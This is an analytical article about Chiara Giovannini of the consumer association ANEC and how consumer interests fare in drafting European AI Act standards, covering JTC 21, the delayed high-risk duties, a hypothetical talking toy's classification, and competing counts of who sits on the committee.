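# Chiara Giovannini on consumer protection in European AI standardisation

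## Chiara Giovannini, ANEC and how European AI standards are made

Chiara Giovannini is Deputy Director-General of ANEC, a Brussels association that represents European consumers in the committees that write technical standards. She leads its work on digital policy, a large part of which now concerns artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, write those standards. ANEC can sit in the drafting groups but has no vote on the result.

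According to her biography for the 2026 International Symposium, Giovannini holds a master's degree in European law and worked for a Swiss consumer organisation before joining ANEC as a programme manager in 2002. ANEC's staff page now lists her twice, as Deputy Director-General and as senior manager for accessibility and digital society. An older ANEC text, from when ANEC's head was still called Secretary-General, lists her as "Deputy Secretary-General", apparently the same post.

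She is a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum and of its expert groups on the Accessibility Act and on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of connected products. She is also a "Sherpa", someone who prepares the discussions of more senior members, in the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, where the Commission discusses standards policy with governments, industry and civil society. The Advisory Forum is large. FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency, counted 174 non-permanent members, chosen from more than 700 applications for two-year terms. CEN and CENELEC are permanent members.

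Giovannini was ANEC's named member of the 2018 High-Level Expert Group on AI, and ANEC dates her appointment to November of that year. Breton (2022), answering for the Commission, said the group's final membership was 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies combined. When the group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, ANEC supported them, as did the digital rights group Access Now and BEUC, the main European consumer organisation. In ANEC's *AI ethic guidance a first step*, the three added that guidelines could only be a beginning. Her involvement therefore began before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it continues into the standards that now support the Act.

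### Who steers ANEC, and what it can do in a committee

ANEC was founded in 1995 and gets most of its funding from EU and EFTA grants. Its General Assembly has one seat for each of the 34 countries in CEN and CENELEC, and each country's consumer organisations agree on one person to fill it. ANEC's *Our members* lists the seats of Croatia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Slovakia and Switzerland as vacant for 2023 to 2027.

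A Steering Committee of up to ten Assembly members sets ANEC's political direction. Seven working groups of consumer professionals, volunteers and sympathetic academics develop its technical positions. Stephen Russell, ANEC's Director-General, described the procedure in *ANEC*, an interview for KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety and standards. A working group decides ANEC's view on a draft standard, and experts it has chosen present that view to the European committee. The Assembly members present the same view to their national standards bodies and ministries. The Digital Society group, chaired by the Lithuanian member, Rusnė Juozapaitienė, handles AI.

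The route through the national capitals matters because, under the national delegation principle, national standards bodies set the positions and cast the votes in CEN and CENELEC. An interest group that wants to change the outcome of a vote has to persuade enough of them. Russell said that in many countries consumer expertise in the national committees is weak or absent, with Germany the most notable exception.

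ANEC's formal standing comes from Annex III of the Standardisation Regulation, the 2012 law that governs how standards support EU legislation. (This is unrelated to Annex III of the AI Act.) Under the Regulation, the Commission funds four European bodies that speak for interests that standardisation tends to under-represent: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and SBS for small businesses. The Commission consults them before it orders new standards. They can send experts to the drafting groups, comment on texts and chair groups. Since 2017, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have also been able to file a formal Opinion when a draft goes to the national bodies for a vote. The Opinion is recorded but does not count towards the result.

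A case from outside AI suggests how much weight such an Opinion carries. In 2023 CEN and CENELEC published three draft standards on the cybersecurity of internet-connected radio equipment, including toys and child-care products. According to ANEC, it withheld its support because the requirements were too general and the test methods unclear, and the drafts failed at that stage. Revised versions went to a formal vote in 2024, and the national bodies approved them although ANEC again withheld its support. An outside consultant then assessed the standards negatively for the Commission, for reasons similar to ANEC's. In January 2025 the Commission accepted them only with restrictions, which gave ANEC part of what it wanted. ANEC's objections may have contributed to this outcome, or the consultant may have found the same faults independently.

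In her training slides, *The role of standards in meeting consumer needs and expectations*, Giovannini (2023) compared the 65 experts whom ANEC appoints to CEN and CENELEC committees with more than 125,000 experts from business. The comparison is a little loose, since it matches one association's delegates with everyone whom business sends and leaves out consumer experts who come through national bodies, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. Her success stories are the common phone charger, child-resistant lighters, sound limits for music players, accessible digital products, and household appliance standards that take account of vulnerable consumers. AI appears once, in a list of new technologies next to blockchain. ANEC built its reputation largely on products whose hazards a laboratory can measure, and much of the later argument about AI is about how far that experience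 applies.

Those slides carry her name as speaker, which is surprisingly rare. Many of ANEC's AI papers name Giovannini as the contact person, but they set out ANEC's positions, which its working groups help to settle and its members then defend in their own countries. Only signed work and reported speech can count as her own view. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC celebrates World Standards Day 2024* (2024), for instance, quotes her as saying that standards "should not overlook the societal implications of AI risks on consumers". According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC joins CEN and CENELEC dialogue on standardization* (2025), she told a meeting that November that standards should reflect how consumers really behave and not idealised assumptions. In *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation*, a legal study that ANEC and BEUC commissioned, Hans Micklitz (2023) thanks her for information,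 but the argument is his. Even in her speeches she speaks for her employer, so where she and ANEC agree, as they nearly always do in public, one cannot tell from the record whether she is speaking from personal conviction or carrying out her mandate.

### From the AI Act to a cited standard

Since 1985, EU product law has mostly had legislators write "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out the technical means. The AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems. Articles 9 to 15 set the essential requirements, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, a set of internal procedures that keeps its products in line with the law. Article 43 covers conformity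 assessment, in which either the provider or an independent body checks that a system meets the requirements.

The Commission starts the work with a standardisation request, a formal order that CEN and CENELEC may decline. It issued the first one for AI in May 2023, when the Act was still under negotiation. ANEC had objected to the draft a year earlier, arguing that definitions could still change and leave the standards out of scope, and that finished standards might pressure Parliament and Council to leave the proposal unchanged. The final text did require a new request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed the first one, citing the adopted Act and "significant delays" in the drafting. The new request covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, under ten headings from risk management to conformity assessment. CEN and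 CENELEC missed its deadline of 31 August 2025, which was ten weeks after the decision. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up for AI in 2021, drafts the standards. ANEC has experts in all its working groups. Seven European Commission officials were registered as observers there, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The observers explain the law and flag problems but do not vote or draft. JTC 21 may build on international standards where these fit the AI Act. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its objectives differ from the Act's.

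JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard for Article 17, EN 18286, which became the first AI Act standard to complete the full process. The draft went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026). During an enquiry, anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies then vote. They narrowly rejected the draft in January 2026. ANEC (2026) linked the rejection to a new fast-track procedure, because several national bodies feared that the text would go straight to publication without proper attention to their comments. The working group revised the draft. The second, formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and this time the standard passed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing from the beginning.

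Before an approved standard can have special legal effect, the Commission must assess whether it satisfies the request and the parts of the law it claims to cover. In other sectors the Commission has often relied on outside experts called HAS consultants, one of whom found fault with the radio equipment standards. For AI it decided to use its own staff in the AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre, while keeping the consultants' checklist. The checklist covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether others can reproduce the tests, and whether the standard strays into interpreting the law. A trial run on all the AI drafts in February 2025 found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

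If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with a table matching the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. It did so for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Citation gives a provider that follows the standard a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission told the Ombudsman that manufacturers are then "automatically deemed compliant". ANEC's *How can standards help consumers trust AI?* explains more exactly that the presumption reverses the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a product has to show that it breaks the law. This is a considerable advantage for the provider, and consumer groups care about single words in a standard because the authority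 carries that burden even when a test in the standard is weak.

The standards are legally voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance by other means. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) therefore overstate the law in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* when they write that the Act will require providers to test products against harmonised standards before affixing the CE mark, which lets a product circulate in the EU. Most companies will probably do so anyway, since they would otherwise have to develop their own case for compliance and bear the burden of proving it.

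A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard's citation, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. France lodged such an objection in December 2025 against a standard for ride-on lawnmowers. If the AI standards prove inadequate, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if a finished standard failed its assessment.

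### Two rulings that raised the stakes

In October 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference, even though a private body wrote it. The Court could therefore interpret the standard as it interprets legislation. For decades before the ruling, lawyers could treat harmonised standards as private documents that were useful in public law. The case began with an Irish builder's complaint about defective stone aggregate. The judgment rests partly on the Commission's control of the standard-setting process, which the Court described as including "detailed monitoring" and a check of the final drafts.

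How much responsibility follows from this is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that the European Commission was failing to apply rule-of-law principles to the AI standards. The Commission answered that it accepts the duty to monitor and check but has no power to interfere with technical content, because standardisation is a "private, independently operating activity". Both statements can be true, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot rewrite one. But where the law allows several solutions, the committee chooses among them, so whoever has votes and experts there is in effect choosing a piece of EU law. This is the strongest legal ground for ANEC's interest in who takes part.

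The second ruling concerns public access to standards. CEN and CENELEC standards are under copyright, and the national bodies sell them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled in the organisations' favour, finding that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing such standards because they are part of EU law. The 2025 request for AI standards therefore warns CEN and CENELEC that members of the public may ask for the resulting standards.

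The Commission reads this judgment narrowly, holding that the overriding interest applies only once a standard has been cited. It therefore keeps drafts, minutes and experts' contributions closed, and argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On that reading, the right of access the Court recognised did not cover EN 18286 until 14 October 2026, four months after the last vote on its text. ANEC's experts could follow the drafts in the working groups, but consumer organisations without a seat there had to wait for the public enquiry.

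## AI in consumer products and the postponed duties of the AI Act

ANEC took a position on the content of the AI Act well before any draft standards were available. In September 2020, while the Commission was still considering its options, ANEC (2020) backed mandatory requirements for all AI applications, with stricter ones for those that pose a high risk. In July 2021, three months after the Commission published its proposal, ANEC (2021) found it too narrow compared with that position. Both papers name Giovannini as the contact.

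### What ANEC asked for

ANEC wanted the law to cover every AI system, because any of them can cause harm and a law limited to certain groups will miss some dangerous ones. Each AI product would undergo a risk assessment, covering the nature of the hazard and its likelihood, and higher-risk products would face stricter rules. The relevant harms included damage to mental health, loss of connectivity, environmental harm and security risks. The Commission chose instead to define the high-risk categories in advance, which is cheaper and lets a firm look up whether its product is in one. ANEC's method would catch products that nobody thought to list, but it would also require an assessment of every product that uses even a little machine learning, including toothbrushes.

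In the papers, ANEC also asked for a test of foreseeable use. A manufacturer defines its product's intended use in the instructions, but consumers use the product in the ways its design encourages. ANEC wanted the law to consider the product's technical features, human behaviour, the other products people use with it and how the seller presents it. The product should be safe in any reasonably foreseeable use. The proposal mentioned foreseeable misuse, but ANEC thought this was not enough. The word "misuse" implies that the consumer has done something wrong, which does not describe a parent who leaves a talking toy switched on in a bedroom overnight.

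ANEC was also concerned about hardware, because the proposal defined an AI system as software. Its example was facial recognition, which can do far more with a network of good cameras than with one low-resolution camera. It proposed to define an AI system as a combination of AI "with hardware or other devices". Taken literally, this would exclude a chatbot with no device attached, although the same paper accepts that such stand-alone systems exist. Both papers also called for updated product liability rules and explicit reliance on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a suspected danger before it is fully proven.

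ANEC objected mainly to the proposal's approach to conformity assessment. The proposal left AI in consumer products to the checks in existing product laws, which legislators had designed for mechanical, chemical or electrical hazards. The maker of an ordinary doll can reasonably test it for small parts and lead because standards describe the tests exactly, but the same maker may not be able to assess a doll that talks. ANEC concluded that most AI toys and connected appliances would get only a self-assessment, even where the AI posed a high risk.

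ANEC's paper left a further problem mostly implicit. Under Article 6(1) of the Act, whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends partly on whether product law requires an outside check. A product that needs no such check is therefore also exempt from the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

### A talking toy under Article 6(1)

Suppose a company sells an internet-connected plush bear that talks with a child through a language model. Article 6(1) of the AI Act could apply, because EU toy law is one of the product laws listed in Annex I. Under that article, an AI system is high-risk if it is either a safety component of a product covered by a listed law or such a product itself, and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product.

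An AI component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give household gas appliances as an example. An AI system that makes combustion more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave the house cold or raise the heating bill.

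The bear's conversation has no protective purpose either. (An AI filter that stops the bear from giving dangerous advice would have one, so adding this safeguard might, oddly, bring the toy under the stricter rules.) The bear's status therefore depends on whether a failure of the conversation would endanger the child. Under the draft guidelines, incorrect outputs can count as failures, and harm to health includes serious psychological trauma, but the danger must be more than theoretical. A bear that tells a four-year-old that batteries are good to eat could plausibly meet this test. The test is harder to apply to a child who gives up her friends for the bear's company, since the toy is working as its maker intended.

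The condition about outside assessment is less of an obstacle than ANEC feared. Toy law can allow a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards to skip the outside check. In the recitals to the new toy safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union, legislators explained that this choice does not affect the classification, so a toy whose AI is a safety component can be high-risk even if its maker is allowed to assess it alone.

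But ANEC's objection about who checks the product still stands. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer that may assess its own toy under toy law can still do so when the toy contains high-risk AI. It must then have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This is stricter than the self-assessment ANEC described in 2021, because the standards would now have to address the AI. It also makes the quality of those standards decisive, because no third party has to check the toy before it goes on sale.

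According to the same recitals, the toy regulation has no particular requirements on AI hazards because toys with AI must comply with the AI Act. But the AI Act's main requirements apply only if the toy meets the test in Article 6(1). If the bear's conversational AI is not a safety component, neither law contains detailed requirements for it.

Other rules would still cover the toy. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that interactive AI systems must now tell users that they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans AI that harmfully exploits people's vulnerabilities. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an internet-connected toy that speaks needs an outside security assessment unless its maker has applied suitable standards or a certification scheme. The new toy regulation adds a general safety requirement, and manufacturers should consider mental health in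 their safety assessments where appropriate. But it applies only from 1 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*, and the 2009 directive applies until then.

It is uncertain how much weight the guidelines will carry. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), the Commission was due to issue them by 2 February 2026. It published the draft on 19 May. Consultation ran until 23 July, with a final version due by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

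### The case for narrower coverage

The Commission says Article 6(1) aims to cover AI that affects the safety of regulated products while "avoiding unnecessary regulatory burdens for low-risk AI enabled products". It expects many consumer systems, such as smart home appliances, to fall outside the article. This is sensible for an oven that learns when its owner likes to bake, since most of the high-risk requirements, such as logging and human oversight, would probably do little to make it safer.

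The bear's maker already has to comply with toy, cybersecurity and general product safety law, each with its own assessment and paperwork. If a product law already protects people from an AI risk, a second set of duties adds cost but no protection.

This argument is weak for toys, because the drafters of the toy regulation relied on the AI Act and so included no detailed AI requirements that it could duplicate. BEUC's *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) raised a related problem with the proposed Act, which set duties for only a narrow group of systems but barred member states from adding their own restrictions on any AI system. On that reading, products outside the high-risk group would lose the protection of national AI rules and gain no European ones. BEUC wanted the Act to regulate connected toys, among other products, adequately and to make outside assessment the rule for high-risk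 systems.

ANEC would have had a better case if it had concentrated on products that talk to children, where the burden argument is weakest. Instead, it asked for requirements on all AI, including AI in appliances, where that argument is strongest, and this left it open to the objection about ovens.

### What the legislators accepted

In May 2023 the two lead committees of the European Parliament agreed on their version of the Act. ANEC published comments on the agreement, and BEUC's *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers* (2023) welcomed it as a clear improvement on the Commission's proposal. Parliament's text included an article of general principles for all AI systems, the closest any institution came to meeting ANEC's 2020 request. The final Act mentions such principles only in a non-binding recital. After negotiators reached a deal that December, BEUC called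 it underwhelming in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), but approved of the ban on social scoring and consumers' right to complain to a public authority.

ANEC did somewhat better on definitions. The final Act calls an AI system "machine-based" and no longer describes it as software, which leaves room for hardware without mentioning cameras or other devices. Intended purpose remains the Act's central concept, but providers of high-risk systems must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase ANEC had found too narrow. The toy regulation is closer to what ANEC wanted, since its recitals call for attention to foreseeable use and children's behaviour, and for due account of the precautionary principle. The AI Act's articles do not mention that principle. ANEC had also asked legislators to add the Low Voltage Directive to Annex I to bring in household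 robots and home automation, but they did not.

ANEC's request on liability succeeded most clearly. The 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. This gives a family harmed by a faulty talking bear a better claim against its maker than before. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over an AI provider's or user's fault, but withdrew it in 2025, so someone harmed by a company's careless use of AI still depends on national fault rules.

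BEUC led the consumer side on much of this. ANEC's 2021 paper refers readers to BEUC for consumer rights and redress, and BEUC asked in its own paper for compensation, a complaints procedure and collective lawsuits. Article 110 of the Act allows collective lawsuits by adding the Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions.

### ANEC's argument against waiting

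By 2025 the dispute had moved from what the Act should cover to when it should apply. The standards were late, and the Commission asked for evidence on simplifying its digital laws. In its reply that September, ANEC (2025) opposed any postponement of the AI Act. The reply names no contact person. Its argument goes roughly like this:

- Harmonised standards are voluntary tools, so the legal duties do not depend on them.
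- The Act already sets out principles, risk categories and duties on which companies can act, and companies are used to standards that change over time.
- The risks to safety and fundamental rights exist today.
- The law should therefore apply on schedule, and the standards can add clarity when they come.

ANEC added that a delay would damage the EU's credibility, because it would show that a slow technical process can hold up a law.

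The premise about voluntary standards is generally correct in law, but the talking toy shows an exception. A toymaker that wants to assess its own high-risk product under Article 43(3) must apply standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements. Without them, it must use an outside body, and many countries were also late in setting up the system for appointing these bodies. If the original dates had stood, some manufacturers might have had neither option.

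The claim that the duties are already clear is only partly right. A company can start work on risk management or logging from the text of the Act, but it cannot easily tell when it has done enough. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. ANEC itself wrote in 2021 that AI standards need objective and measurable requirements for anyone to judge conformity objectively. If so, even a careful firm cannot know from the Act alone that it complies, as the Commission and much of industry were saying.

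Hardly anyone denied that the risks already exist, but people disagreed about whether the duties would reduce them if firms and authorities could not yet apply those duties consistently.

ANEC blamed the delay on technical difficulty, poor understanding of what the standards had to contain and how to draft them, inefficient management, and "obfuscation", though it did not say by whom. ANEC sits in the drafting groups, so it has first-hand knowledge, but it is also a party to the disputes there. The Commission's trial assessment of February 2025 found problems with the drafts' level of detail, which is consistent with the complaint about understanding but does not show that anyone was stalling.

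### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission did not follow ANEC's advice. Two months later it published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its proposal to amend the Act. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was published in the Official Journal of the European Union and entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

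For the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products under Annex I, including toys, they were postponed by a year to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, legislators said they did this mainly because standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

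The missing authorities justify postponement better than the missing standards do. The Commission could have filled part of the gap in standards by adopting common specifications, a fallback that ANEC had supported in 2021 on condition that the Commission consulted widely, but it chose not to. Its own classification guidelines were also late, which makes it a little awkward for the Commission to cite a lack of guidance as a reason for delay.

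A grace period also makes the new date matter more than it seems to. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A toy bear that goes on sale in July 2028 could stay in the shops for years, as long as its design does not change significantly.

The Omnibus narrowed product coverage too:

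- A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.
- An outside assessment that a product needs solely for other reasons, such as radio interference, no longer counts towards high-risk status. This will keep out many connected appliances.
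- Machinery moved to the part of Annex I where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can fall away. The overall level of protection may not drop.

Legislators also stated that manufacturers do not have to choose an outside assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI. This is nearly the opposite of what BEUC asked for in 2021, and it confirms the arrangement ANEC had objected to.

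The Omnibus made one change that ANEC's position supported, though in a part of the Act that has little to do with appliances. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered systems built for that purpose, as well as systems where such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Providers cannot use a system's stated purpose as a defence, and ANEC had wanted the law to treat AI products in general the same way.

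While Parliament and the Council were negotiating, ANEC returned to conformity assessment in a paper on the general framework for EU product law, which again listed Giovannini as the contact. ANEC (2026) described the CE mark as a manufacturer's self-declaration that consumers often mistake for a safety label. It also called for mandatory accreditation of the outside bodies that assess products, because checks on their competence vary between countries. This qualifies ANEC's older demand that more AI toys go to outside assessors, which helps only if the assessors understand AI.

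### Which standards are ready

Legislators postponed the duties partly to allow time for the standards, few of which are ready so far. In July 2026, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and another 35 in preparation (*AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). Most of the published documents, such as technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, do not set requirements under the Act. The table shows the main documents for the Act's requirements.

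| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | Drafts in July 2026 |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft in July 2026 |
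| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | Draft in July 2026 |

Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) that the first standard was cited only in October, so companies would have had no cited standard on the original start date of 2 August 2026. The Commission was therefore right about the facts, even if ANEC was right that the law did not strictly require it to wait.

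EN 18286 covers how a company organises itself, but whether the maker of the talking bear can assess the toy itself depends on standards for the AI system, from risk management to cybersecurity. If those are not ready by August 2028, and the Commission still has not written common specifications, manufacturers will have to take high-risk toys to an outside assessor. ANEC would then get the independent check it asked for in 2021, but only because the standards were late.

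## Who writes the AI standards: consumer groups and industry in JTC 21

The maker of a high-risk AI toy can assess its own product only if suitable standards exist, so the people who write those standards in JTC 21 largely decide how demanding the assessment will be. ANEC writes in *Ongoing and past projects*, a web page inviting other civil society groups to take part, that industry sends "the vast majority of experts drafting AI standards". The Commission has cited a survey that suggests otherwise.

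### What a seat costs

ANEC is free to take part in JTC 21, but the amount of work makes this difficult. In late 2025 one working group was going through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on a single draft, on risk management, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). That spring, JTC 21 had published a paper on how its experts could manage the stress of their workload. A company that sells AI can assign an engineer to this work for years and treat the salary as a business expense, because a standard that suits its product will save it money later, but a consumer group has no product from which to recover the cost. ANEC tells newcomers that they will often have to hire an outside expert.

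In July 2025, ANEC gave figures for its resources in a reply on the revision of the Standardisation Regulation, with Giovannini and Stephen Russell listed as contacts (ANEC, 2025). Its EU funding was about €400,000 lower in real terms in 2025 than in 2007, although it had more subjects to cover. It had raised €1.4 million from other sources since 2017, or roughly €170,000 a year, covering less than half of the gap. ANEC said its resources made it "difficult (if not impossible)" to work as effectively as multinationals in JTC 21 while also supporting its members at home. It also cannot systematically follow the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, although most of the documents JTC 21 had published by May 2025 originated there.

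The European Commission told the Ombudsman that ANEC receives an average operating grant of €1.37 million a year for all its fields, from child safety to AI. ECOS gets €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while SBS gets €1.65 million in a different type of grant. The Commission added that total funding for the four bodies grew between 2015 and 2023 and covers most of their costs. This doesn't contradict ANEC's complaint, because the Commission's total starts from a different year and includes three other organisations. A grant that covers most of ANEC's current work can still be far too small for it to keep up with a large technology company.

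The voting system adds to the problem because national bodies hold the votes, and they often have no consumer expert. A multinational with seats in the working groups can also seek a place on the national committee of each country where it has an office. More money for ANEC in Brussels would not change this, so ANEC wants member states to be required to support consumer participation at national level. It also points out that the Standardisation Regulation requires only efforts to include weaker interests. Standards bodies can therefore comply by inviting consumer groups to meetings, even if the groups have no influence.

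Giovannini spoke about these barriers to CEN and CENELEC members and representatives of the EU institutions at an event on 17 November 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC, she asked for waived participation fees, free access to drafts and better training for groups that represent society. She also said that umbrella groups such as ANEC still needed EU and EFTA support, and that they complement the national delegation principle. Her reported requests did not include a vote for ANEC.

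Waiving fees would cost the standards bodies fairly little and could help a small consumer organisation join its own country's committee. It would help less with the workload, since several years of an expert's time costs far more than a fee. Her other request, that standards reflect how consumers really behave, is probably the best reason to include consumer experts. An engineer writing a requirement for human oversight may assume that users read the warning on the screen, but someone who has spent years handling complaints knows how often they do not.

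### ANEC's work in the committee

Besides sending experts to every working group, ANEC tried in 2025 to strengthen its position at national level. With money from the European AI & Society Fund, it set up an AI and consumers Task Force of nine experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April for training and for discussions with the Commission's AI Office and CEN-CENELEC staff. According to ETUC's June 2025 newsletter, the training was to prepare them for the national "mirror committees", which form each country's position on JTC 21's work. They would also help ANEC's AI experts draft comments for use in those committees.

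This was a sensible use of a small budget because it put people where votes are cast. But CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, and the Task Force was a pilot due to run only until the end of the year.

ANEC also helps lead JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group, which SBS and ETUC started in January 2023. ETUC reported in April 2025 that Cezara Popovici of ANEC had become co-chair that spring, alongside Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC. The group meets monthly, surveys the committee's experts, organises workshops and helps produce the newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers. It does not draft standards. SBS has a more powerful position because it chairs the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission mentions no comparable post for ANEC.

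Much of ANEC's other AI work in 2025 was teaching. ANEC published a factsheet on the planned trustworthiness standard and held public webinars on fundamental rights in April and October and on consumer vulnerability in December. The April webinar had 78 participants. For the October webinar, ANEC prepared a checklist to help civil society groups comment on draft standards during public enquiry.

It is hard to establish whether any of this has changed a standard. No public document identifies a clause in an AI draft that JTC 21 rewrote because of an ANEC comment. CEN-CENELEC credited ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286, the quality management standard, but did not say what they contributed. Even if ANEC had such evidence, the confidentiality rules would make it difficult to publish. Working documents must stay within the bodies that take part, and the code of conduct bars participants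 from revealing who said what without consent. Anyone can compare an enquiry draft with the published standard, but the comparison will not show who asked for a change. ANEC may have influenced the drafts considerably, but outsiders, including the foundation that paid for the Task Force, have to rely on ANEC's own account.

### Two counts of the same committee

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21 for a report in January 2025. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% (about 13 people) from civil society. The group put these figures to the European Commission. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It added that JTC 21 had more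 than 200 registered experts and that there were no official figures on their backgrounds yet.

The Inclusiveness task group sent out a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 to produce such figures. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said the results showed that more than half of the committee's experts were independents or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. In that reply, it did not address its earlier statement about an industry majority.

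The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, which requires a login. According to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, the survey covered respondents' nationality, gender, experience, available time, knowledge of the AI Act and the interests they represent. The newsletter gives no percentages.

The two counts could both be correct despite seeming to conflict, partly because of how they classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, whereas the questionnaire had a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant might choose. The real numbers are not public, but consider a hypothetical committee of 40 company employees, 20 self-employed consultants and 40 people from universities, public bodies and civil society. The first method would classify 60% of its members as corporate, while the second could place 60% outside industry. Which method is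 better depends on who pays the consultants, which neither count shows.

The counts also cover different people. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 names out of more than 200. A majority of those 143 could be as few as 72 people, or 36% of 200, so its count alone does not prove that industry has a majority of the whole committee. The questionnaire covers only those who answered it. A diversity survey from a group led by a trade unionist and a consumer advocate may have appealed more to civil society experts than to engineers from large companies, but without the response rate this is a guess.

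The Commission could not have checked either figure against the membership list. It told the Ombudsman that the list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Its statement in January 2025 that industry had a majority must therefore have been based on something else, perhaps what its officials saw in meetings.

Even if the questionnaire is accurate, it does not refute ANEC's complaint that civil society experts are few. The majority it reports combines four groups, and a professor of computer science or a ministry official does not necessarily speak for consumers. Civil society could make up 9% of the committee and still be part of that majority. The labels are also used loosely. ETUC's newsletter lists SBS, which represents small businesses, among the civil society organisations at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, although some of those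 businesses will have to comply with the standards themselves.

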